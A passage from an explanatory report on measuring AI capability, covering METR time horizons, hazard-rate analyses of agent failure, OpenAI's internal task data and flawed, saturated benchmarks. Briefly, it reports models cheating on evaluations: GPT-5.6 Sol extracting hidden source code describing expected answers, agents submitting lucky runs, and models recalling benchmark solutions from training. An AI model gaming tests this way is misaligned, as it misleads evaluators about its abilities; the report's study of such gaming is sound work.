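| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The computer-use result is hard to reconcile with a single scale of difficulty. Models that could do programming tasks that take a person an hour or two failed at on-screen tasks that take a person a few minutes. The paper on OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined, a problem that people who can solve contest mathematics problems don't usually have.

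A large gap in horizons can still mean a short delay. If horizons double every four months, a model whose horizon is 50 times shorter than the others' will reach their current level after 5.6 doublings, or just under two years. METR estimated a delay of about that length for computer use. The horizon for self-driving was growing more slowly, so it was falling further behind.

These horizons are now far out of date, and some were rough to begin with. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 instead of measuring it. The differences between fields are better supported than any single horizon estimate.

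For videos, length barely predicted difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 16 hours. METR wondered whether long videos contain more irrelevant material, so it tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling that amount lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero.

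A person can skip to the relevant part of a video, so its length doesn't measure how long they need to answer a question about it. This result therefore isn't quite a failure of human time as a predictor. METR suggests that a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps than one about a short video. It also found that the price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether o1 could do it.

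A more serious problem appeared on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Questions that took people longer were harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but much less so for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. As models approached the maximum score, their remaining errors had little to do with how long people took. This fits the results on exam questions.

### Why the numbers are uncertain

Measuring the best models' horizons depends on the longest tasks, and METR had few of those. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By the end of February, models could do so many of the tasks that the new set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

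There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because it removed a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

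The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated time horizons. A logistic curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the curve became steeper because it no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

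Human times are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. It had no usable human times for 21 of the original tasks, so researchers estimated them. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 4. Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the range. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would cut the strongest models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but it can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

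An opposite error makes time horizons look too short. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and nearly half of the attempts at the longer original tasks failed. A task that most people give up on is harder than its average time suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, so the growth of horizons is more certain than their length. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks, and therefore the newest models' horizons, look too short.

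The choice of which people to time makes an even bigger difference. Kwa and colleagues compared two groups on problems from METR's code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A horizon of 100 minutes based on contractors' times would shrink to between 6 and 20 minutes if it were based on maintainers' times.

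Automatic scoring can also give AI too much credit. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a colleague would want to use it. METR found that its agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Models can also earn credit by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

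### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The Information reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold per year.

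So far, this is what the common-scale picture predicts for tasks that a program can check. The new tasks also make measurements at this task length more reliable, although Newsroom America describes the times people need for them as estimates, and such estimates can be far off.

In METR's tests of judgement, however, models did worse than people. The tasks matter for automating AI research and included designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Neither of these gives a model quick feedback. An agent can run its code, see an error and try again, but it gets no comparable signal that an evaluation would be useless or that an argument is weak.

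Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than a week. If models that can do a week's programming are still worse than people at scoring arguments, human time can't be a common measure of difficulty for both kinds of work. That strongly supports the view that AI's limits follow a different pattern from human limits, but philosophy has no answer key. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, its tasks included a dataset of conceptual arguments that had already been rated. If a model is scored on its agreement with such ratings, it will lose marks for disagreeing even when it is right.

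It's also unclear how far behind models are at designing evaluations. METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to Faisal's summary, no model cleared the bar on work that requires judgement. Perhaps a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. The ratings suggest that models are improving at this too, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

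METR's tests of individual models show the same contrast. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on the 38 hardest of METR's software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR (2026) found the later Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better at verifiable tasks but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

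### How agents do on OpenAI's own work

A company's real work is a good test of whether benchmark results apply outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how often agents completed tasks that the company's researchers gave them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

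Agents succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer, as they did on METR's tasks. The kind of work also mattered a great deal. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Those two kinds of task may also differ in length, which could explain some of the difference in success rate. In October, the success rate was 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours and 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. At that rate, inference tasks would have to take people about 40 times as long as checks on training runs to account for the whole difference. That seems unlikely if people do both as ordinary pieces of work. So tasks within a single company's research probably differ a lot in difficulty for reasons other than how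 long they take people.

The improvement since March is harder to interpret. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed, so agents may have become better or researchers may have become better at choosing what to give them. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, researchers who delegate equal numbers of each will see an overall success rate of 52%. If they instead delegate four of the easier kind for every one of the harder kind, the rate rises to 68% without any improvement in the agents. A change in the mix can also hide improvement, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

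### Naam's argument against the benchmarks

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from OpenAI employees than on METR's original tasks, and that people disagree about what this means. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that data from inside AI companies contradicts the benchmark trend. He estimated METR-style horizons for models from their scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared them with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's internal data. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from ECI were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's.

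Naam also argues that the gap is growing. Based on benchmarks, he puts the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes.

The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check. If each task is in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives the following horizons:

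| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are close to Naam's estimate and hardly grew in seven months, which supports his claim that agents are becoming reliable much more slowly than benchmarks suggest. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, a doubling time of about five months, which is not much longer than METR's 3.6 months. So whether OpenAI's data contradicts the trend depends largely on which success rate is used. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones it is based on.

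One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that ECI might not be the best measure. It estimates a horizon indirectly, and METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours until November, so a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success is an extrapolation.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the factor of 133, which compares the best models anywhere with the ones OpenAI was using. It can't explain the factor of 33, because Naam got that figure by comparing the benchmark and internal results of the same models.

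The objection about impossible tasks seems more important. METR tries to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but researchers may unknowingly give an agent an idea that can't work or a job that requires access it doesn't have. Even a small share of such tasks has a huge effect on an 80% horizon. For the model in the earlier example, with a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 100 minutes on possible tasks, the effect would be:

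| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 77 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 15% | 66 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 19% | 58 minutes | 38 seconds |
| 20% | 55 minutes | None |

If 19% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be about 32 times too short, almost exactly the gap that Naam found for OpenAI. The 50% horizon would fall by less than half. This doesn't show that 19% of OpenAI's tasks are impossible, but it does show that a ratio of 80% horizons is a fragile way to compare a cleaned-up benchmark with real work.

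Differences in whose times were used could also explain much of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, they are closer to the times of METR's maintainers than to those of METR's contractors. A factor of 5 to 18 from that difference alone would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon greatly overstates how much real work a company can hand to an agent and expect to get done. His comparison is weaker evidence that real tasks are harder for AI than for people, because people might also take longer or fail more often if they attempted those tasks with no background. OpenAI could test this by paying outside contractors to attempt a sample of the tasks it gives its agents. If the contractors finished most of the tasks that agents fail, without taking much longer than the estimates, the gap would reflect a real difference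 between human and AI limits.

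## Comparing how success falls with task length in people and AI

A 50% time horizon is one point on the curve of success rate against task length, so a person and an AI could have the same horizon and still differ a lot on shorter and longer tasks. If AI's success rate fell faster with task length than people's, AI might have a weakness people don't share, such as difficulty recovering from mistakes. Researchers have looked for this difference using survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail.

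### A constant risk of failure

A survival curve shows the share of a group that has not yet failed after a given time. The hazard rate is the chance that each remaining member will fail in the next moment. A person's risk of dying is high just after birth, very low for decades, then high again in old age. A radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in the next minute however old it is. Because this hazard rate is constant, half of the remaining atoms decay in each half-life.

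Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents fail in roughly the way atoms decay. He measured time by how long a person would need, as METR does, and suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its 50% horizon, T, is then its half-life, and its chance of success on a task of length t is:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

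An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This would happen if a task were a long series of steps that all had to go right, and the agent rarely recovered from an error. It would also explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

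The formula also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to be more reliable. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t/T = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. In METR's data, 80% horizons were between a quarter and a sixth of 50% horizons. Ord argued that a quarter, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is close enough to a third given the noise in the data, but noise is less likely to explain a sixth.

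A constant hazard fits people much less well. The people METR tested succeeded at about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the prediction for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, and that this could reveal an important inefficiency in current AI.

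### A risk that seems to fall

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rise or fall. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, its curve is:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

The shape parameter, k, determines how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer a solver has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

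Hamilton estimated a k of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Every model's k was below 1. Here is what those shapes would mean for three solvers with the same 50% horizon:

| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard, k = 1 | Typical AI shape, k = 0.6 | Human shape, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
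| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The last figure in the human column agrees with the success rate of over 20% that METR found at 12 hours. The AI shapes also fit METR's data better than a constant hazard does, because the 80% horizon is between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon, which implies a k between about 0.8 and 0.6.

These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life after all. He also noted that newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but that k had hardly changed, so the shape of their curves remained different from the human one. If this is right, AI could match people's 50% horizon and still do worse on very long tasks.

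The choice of curve is uncertain. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one and found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success but differ greatly at the extremes. According to Ord, the Weibull curve implies a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates could take more than 10,000 easy tasks, but METR has only a few hundred tasks of any kind.

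### How a mixture of tasks produces the same curve

A more basic problem is that METR's curves compare success across different tasks, rather than tracking an agent's risk of failure hour by hour through a single 12-hour task. A curve could therefore flatten either because the risk falls during a task or because some tasks of any given length are much easier than others.

Suppose a solver faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, and its hazard is constant on each. Its half-life is 10 hours on the easier kind and 30 minutes on the harder kind.

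| Task length | Success on the easier kind | Success on the harder kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 50% | 73% |
| 1.5 hours | 90% | 13% | 51% |
| 3 hours | 81% | 2% | 41% |
| 12 hours | 44% | 0% | 22% |

This solver's average success rates on 1.5-hour and 12-hour tasks almost exactly match those METR found for people, yet it never becomes less likely to fail as it works. Its average falls slowly on long tasks because nearly all its successes there come from the easier kind.

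Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how far it goes. METR's logistic curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. (METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length is a β of 0.87 in this form.) If β is 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly this curve. That condition is easy to check, because β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's measured ratios of a quarter to a sixth satisfy it.

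If β is below 1, tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards can all produce the same curve, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't show which kind of hazard the tasks have. A Weibull fit has the same problem. In Zhao's model, where each task's difficulty multiplies its hazard by a constant, the fitted k is a lower bound on the true shape within a task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the fit gave a k of 0.53.

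Hamilton's estimates therefore imply a shape of at least 0.37 for people and at least 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. The true values could both be 1, or people's could be higher than AI's. The fits don't establish that people's risk of failure falls faster than AI's as they work, or that it falls at all.

### What repeated runs can add

Running an agent several times on the same task helps show how much of its failure comes from differences between tasks. At the agent's 50% horizon, two independent runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time if the agent had an even chance on every task, but 50% of the time if it always succeeded at half of the tasks and never at the rest. The more often runs of the same task have the same result, the more of the failure comes from differences between tasks.

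Zhao shows how to get from this agreement to the shape of the hazard. Two runs must get through twice as much accumulated risk as one. With a constant hazard, risk doubles when the length of the task doubles, so two runs both succeed at a given length as often as one run succeeds at twice that length. With a rising hazard, risk doubles sooner, and with a falling hazard, later. In general, the chance that both runs succeed is S(2^(1/k) × t), which at the 50% horizon is:

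1 / (1 + 2^(β/k))

For a curve with a slope β of 0.8, this gives:

| Shape within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling hazard, k = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Constant hazard, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Rising hazard, k = 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Nguyen and Fithian report that when one AI attempted the same task repeatedly in METR's data, all its runs had the same result 83% of the time. If task length alone had determined the chance of success, the figure would have been about 60%. So the mixture problem does occur in practice, which fits GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks of similar length.

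When Zhao applied the method to METR's data, none of the main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. All five of the strongest models in METR's older data seemed to have a rising hazard. In the newer data, nine of ten did, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, leaving out those with times METR had estimated. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper that independently found shapes above 1 after correcting for differences between tasks.

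These results depend on three assumptions. Runs of the same task must be independent, so a server fault that ruins several runs at once would distort the results. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. The opening steps of a long task must also be no harder than they would be as a separate short task. Without that last assumption, comparing one-hour and ten-hour tasks can't establish what happens between the first hour and the tenth.

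### When the first steps get harder

Zhao tested the last assumption in four experiments, using arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. The model gets a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies its current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. Each 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, so a model that can do those 24 steps should do them equally well in both.

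It didn't. In the first experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. The other experiments, each with 100 new problems, gave similar results:

| Experiment | Model | Steps scored | Drop in accuracy when the problem was twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 15.5 percentage points |
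| Replication, with two settings for how the model chose words | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Test of possible causes | Qwen3-8B | First 24 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | First 48 | 31.5 points |

A longer problem requires the model to do more steps and read longer lists. Zhao separated these effects by giving Qwen3-8B the long lists but asking for only the first 24 results. The longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps had little clear effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the drop in accuracy, and asking for more steps also seemed to matter. For both models, the request for fewer steps came with an extra instruction, so the separation isn't perfect.

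In these experiments, much of what looked like fatigue was difficulty handling a larger input, even though the longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, its error rate fell back to about its level on short problems. In real work, someone would first have to check that the intermediate result was correct.

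The experiments show that the assumption can fail, but they used two small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may be very different for leading agents writing software. If longer software tasks also come with more files and instructions, agents may do worse on them from the beginning, and researchers can't use METR's pass-or-fail scores to distinguish that from a risk of failure that rises as the work goes on. Zhao recommends recording whether an agent is still on track at fixed checkpoints, and designing some long tasks to begin with a complete shorter task.

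### What the human curve measures

Zhao's method is hard to apply to people because a person who has solved a task once will find it easier the next time, whereas an AI can attempt it eight times without remembering the earlier attempts. METR instead has several people attempt the same task, but they differ in skill.

METR fits a separate curve to each AI model but combines all the human attempts into one curve, which creates another mixture. If some people are much more skilled than others, the combined curve will fall more slowly than any individual's, for the same reason as in the example with two kinds of task. So we should expect a lower k for people even if every person and every AI had a hazard of the same shape.

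The attempts also come from different groups of people. METR's own staff did the tasks that take under a minute, succeeding in 236 of 249 attempts, and outside contractors did the longer ones. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems with an eight-hour limit, METR set the pass mark at the average human score, so roughly half of the people would pass regardless of skill. If METR's human curve includes the RE-Bench attempts, people look better on long tasks as a result.

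Other features of the data make people look worse. Kwa and colleagues say that contractors earned bonuses for success, and could often expect to earn more by guessing or giving up early and moving to another task. Some seem to have lacked the right expertise, been interrupted or become bored. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task and would have expected a human horizon of about eight hours. It calls the measured 1.5 hours artificially low. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) also says that people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

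Giving up could make the curve flatter or steeper, depending on which tasks contractors abandoned. If they abandoned tasks of every length equally often, their failures on short tasks would make the curve flatter. If they mostly abandoned long tasks, the curve would be steeper, and motivated people would do even better on long tasks than METR's data suggests. The curve fitted to the human results implies a 27% failure rate on tasks of about 11 minutes, which seems far too high to reflect the limits of skilled professionals' ability.

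Agents' logs offer more direct evidence about recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's. Giving up or submitting an answer too soon accounted for 8 of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's. Reasoning models had therefore become much better at trying something else when an action failed. METR's contractors shared these models' most common failure, though presumably for different reasons. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks.

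In METR's data, people's success fell more slowly with task length than AI's. This difference could come from the choice of people and how METR paid them, so it is weak evidence that people have a special ability to keep long work on track.

### More time on the same task

Keeping the task fixed and varying the time avoids much of this difficulty. METR did this with RE-Bench in 2024, scoring people and AI agents by how much they improved a result, such as the speed of a program. Agents scored higher when both had two hours, but people gained more from extra time and scored higher when both had longer.

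In July 2026, METR (2026) still described agents as better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, although the benchmarks it cited were from 2024 and 2025. It proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which a person and an agent would make equal progress. A budget in dollars can include both an agent's computing costs and a person's wages.

METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already reduced the training time to about 86 seconds. Based mainly on interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that a person needs around 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, to make training another 1% faster. It then had agents try to beat the record, with a total budget of over $10,000.

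The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs, because the models had only picked out lucky runs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The best expenditure horizon, beyond which paying a person would have been the better use of money, was around $3,000. That is equivalent to about 20 hours of human work or a gain of a little over 1%.

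An agent can be better value than a person for the first $3,000 but not for the next. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the others, so running it again doesn't help once the low ones are gone. People are slower but can reach higher. On this account, agents fall behind because they can't find certain kinds of improvement, not because they make more mistakes the longer they work.

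The NanoGPT result can't be compared directly with RE-Bench, because years of expert work had already removed the easy gains. METR's setup was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have led to larger improvements, but its estimate of human costs is very rough. METR also didn't test people working with AI, who might do better than either alone.

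Some evidence suggests that newer agents make better use of large budgets. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that newer models gain disproportionately from extra computing power during a task. It also found that agents need more computing power for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed budget cuts them off on the longest tasks first. Part of the fall in AI's success with task length may therefore reflect how much testers were willing to spend. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since METR's test, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. If such models keep improving their results for as long as people do, there may no longer be a budget at which people catch up, and METR's expenditure horizon would no longer exist.

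## Judging whether progress stops at human level

The shared-ceiling picture predicts that AI progress on most tasks slows near the best human level. Many benchmark scores have flattened at about that level, but scores also flatten when a test is too easy, its answer key is wrong, or companies stop working on the task. A flat score is evidence of a limit only if researchers can rule out these other causes.

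### Why scores flatten

Scores on any test with a maximum eventually flatten. Suppose a model's error rate halves every year, so its accuracy goes from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The yearly gain shrinks from 10 points to 2.5, even though the model is improving at a constant rate. Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale solves this problem, because steady halving looks like a straight line.

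It doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect solver will score about 92%, because it loses marks for answering those questions correctly. The same improving model would then get these results:

| | True accuracy | Score | Errors according to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80% | 73.6% | 26.4% |
| Year 2 | 90% | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| Year 3 | 95% | 87.4% | 12.6% |
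| Year 4 | 97.5% | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Perfect solver | 100% | 92% | 8% |

The true error rate still halves every year, but the measured rate falls by 35%, then 27%, then 18%, so progress seems to be slowing on either kind of plot.

Errors in an answer key can make models and human experts appear to share a limit, because both lose marks on the same questions. Experts who know the answers to 98% of the questions would score about 90% on this test, so a model that levelled off at 92% would seem to have stopped just above human level. Something similar may have happened on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, where leading models score over 90%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found errors in the answers to 6.5% of MMLU's questions. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score only about 93.5%.

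Each explanation for a flat score calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The test has run out of hard items | Give the models a harder test of the same skill | Scores start low and rise again |
| The answer key is wrong | Ask experts to audit the items that the best models miss | Many of the "errors" are correct answers |
| Companies moved their effort elsewhere | See what happens when someone works on the task again | Scores rise without any new method |
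| The systems have reached a limit | Use scores without a maximum, or contests between systems | Results stay flat despite continued effort |

The last explanation is the hardest to establish because it depends on ruling out the others. An audit should also include some items that the models got right, because scores on a lenient test, or one that models have seen in training, can keep rising after real progress has stopped.

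### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024, had several of these problems at once. In each of its 500 tasks, which come from 12 open-source software projects, the model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), the best score rose quickly at first, but then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

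To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details the description didn't mention. For example, one task's tests rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name programmers would have to guess. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

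About 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. A solver that completed every sound task and failed every flawed one would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record. A skilled programmer would also fail most of the flawed tasks, so AI and people could easily have seemed to share the same limit.

Some models got past this barrier partly by remembering material from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and stopped reporting them. Epoch AI now labels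 the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with longer and more realistic tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This rise is strong evidence that the slowdown on the older benchmark wasn't caused by a general limit on AI's coding ability.

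However, OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. Passing every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had weak tests that let incomplete work through, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. In its February audit, OpenAI had found much less memorisation on SWE-bench Pro than on the older benchmark, so most of the rise was probably real. The last ten points or so are hard to trust. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models.

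Harder tests can also quickly become too easy, as METR found with its long tasks. A score with no maximum avoids this problem, and games have provided such scores for decades.

### How long AI took to become better than people at games

In 2020, the research group AI Impacts estimated how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players in several games. It also looked at image recognition on ImageNet.

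| Task | Range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years (1957 to 2006) |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to strong professional | About 21 years (1998 to 2018) |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The draughts and ImageNet figures come from AI Impacts (2020), and the StarCraft figures come from Korzekwa (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. Korzekwa notes that AI compares less well with people at StarCraft if it is limited to giving commands at human speed.

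These times show that the range from beginner to champion can be wide, but they don't show whether AI slowed down near the top. The best data on that comes from chess, where players have Elo ratings. A player rated 400 above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as many points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the best program at about 800 in 1957, 2902 in 2006, when it passed the best human rating, and 3558 in 2020.

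On those figures, programs gained an average of 43 rating points a year before they passed the best human players and 47 a year afterwards. If human and machine ratings were fully comparable, the highest-rated human in history, at 2882, could expect to score about 2% against the best program of 2020.

The early ratings are rough, and machines get their ratings mostly by playing other machines. The averages could also hide a pause around human level, though any pause was temporary.

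Go programs improved even faster after reaching the level of the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that a new version, announced in October, won 89 of 100 games against the May version. That equals a lead of about 360 Elo points after five months. The gain against other opponents may have been smaller, because a program can be unusually good at beating its predecessor.

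Chess and Go are therefore counterexamples to the idea that progress naturally slows at human level. But AI can practise games far more easily than it can practise most work.

### Recent crossings of expert level

In a July 2026 survey covering a wider range of tasks, Margondai and colleagues found that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years.

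GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, is one of the clearest examples of AI progress continuing past human level. In late 2023, experts scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised, while the best model scored 39%. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.7%. Scores did not cluster around expert level, as we would expect if it were a natural stopping point.

Another example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students with new problems every year. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, but they needed experts to translate the problems into formal language and took days to solve some of them. A year later, Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit and scored 35, enough for a gold medal.

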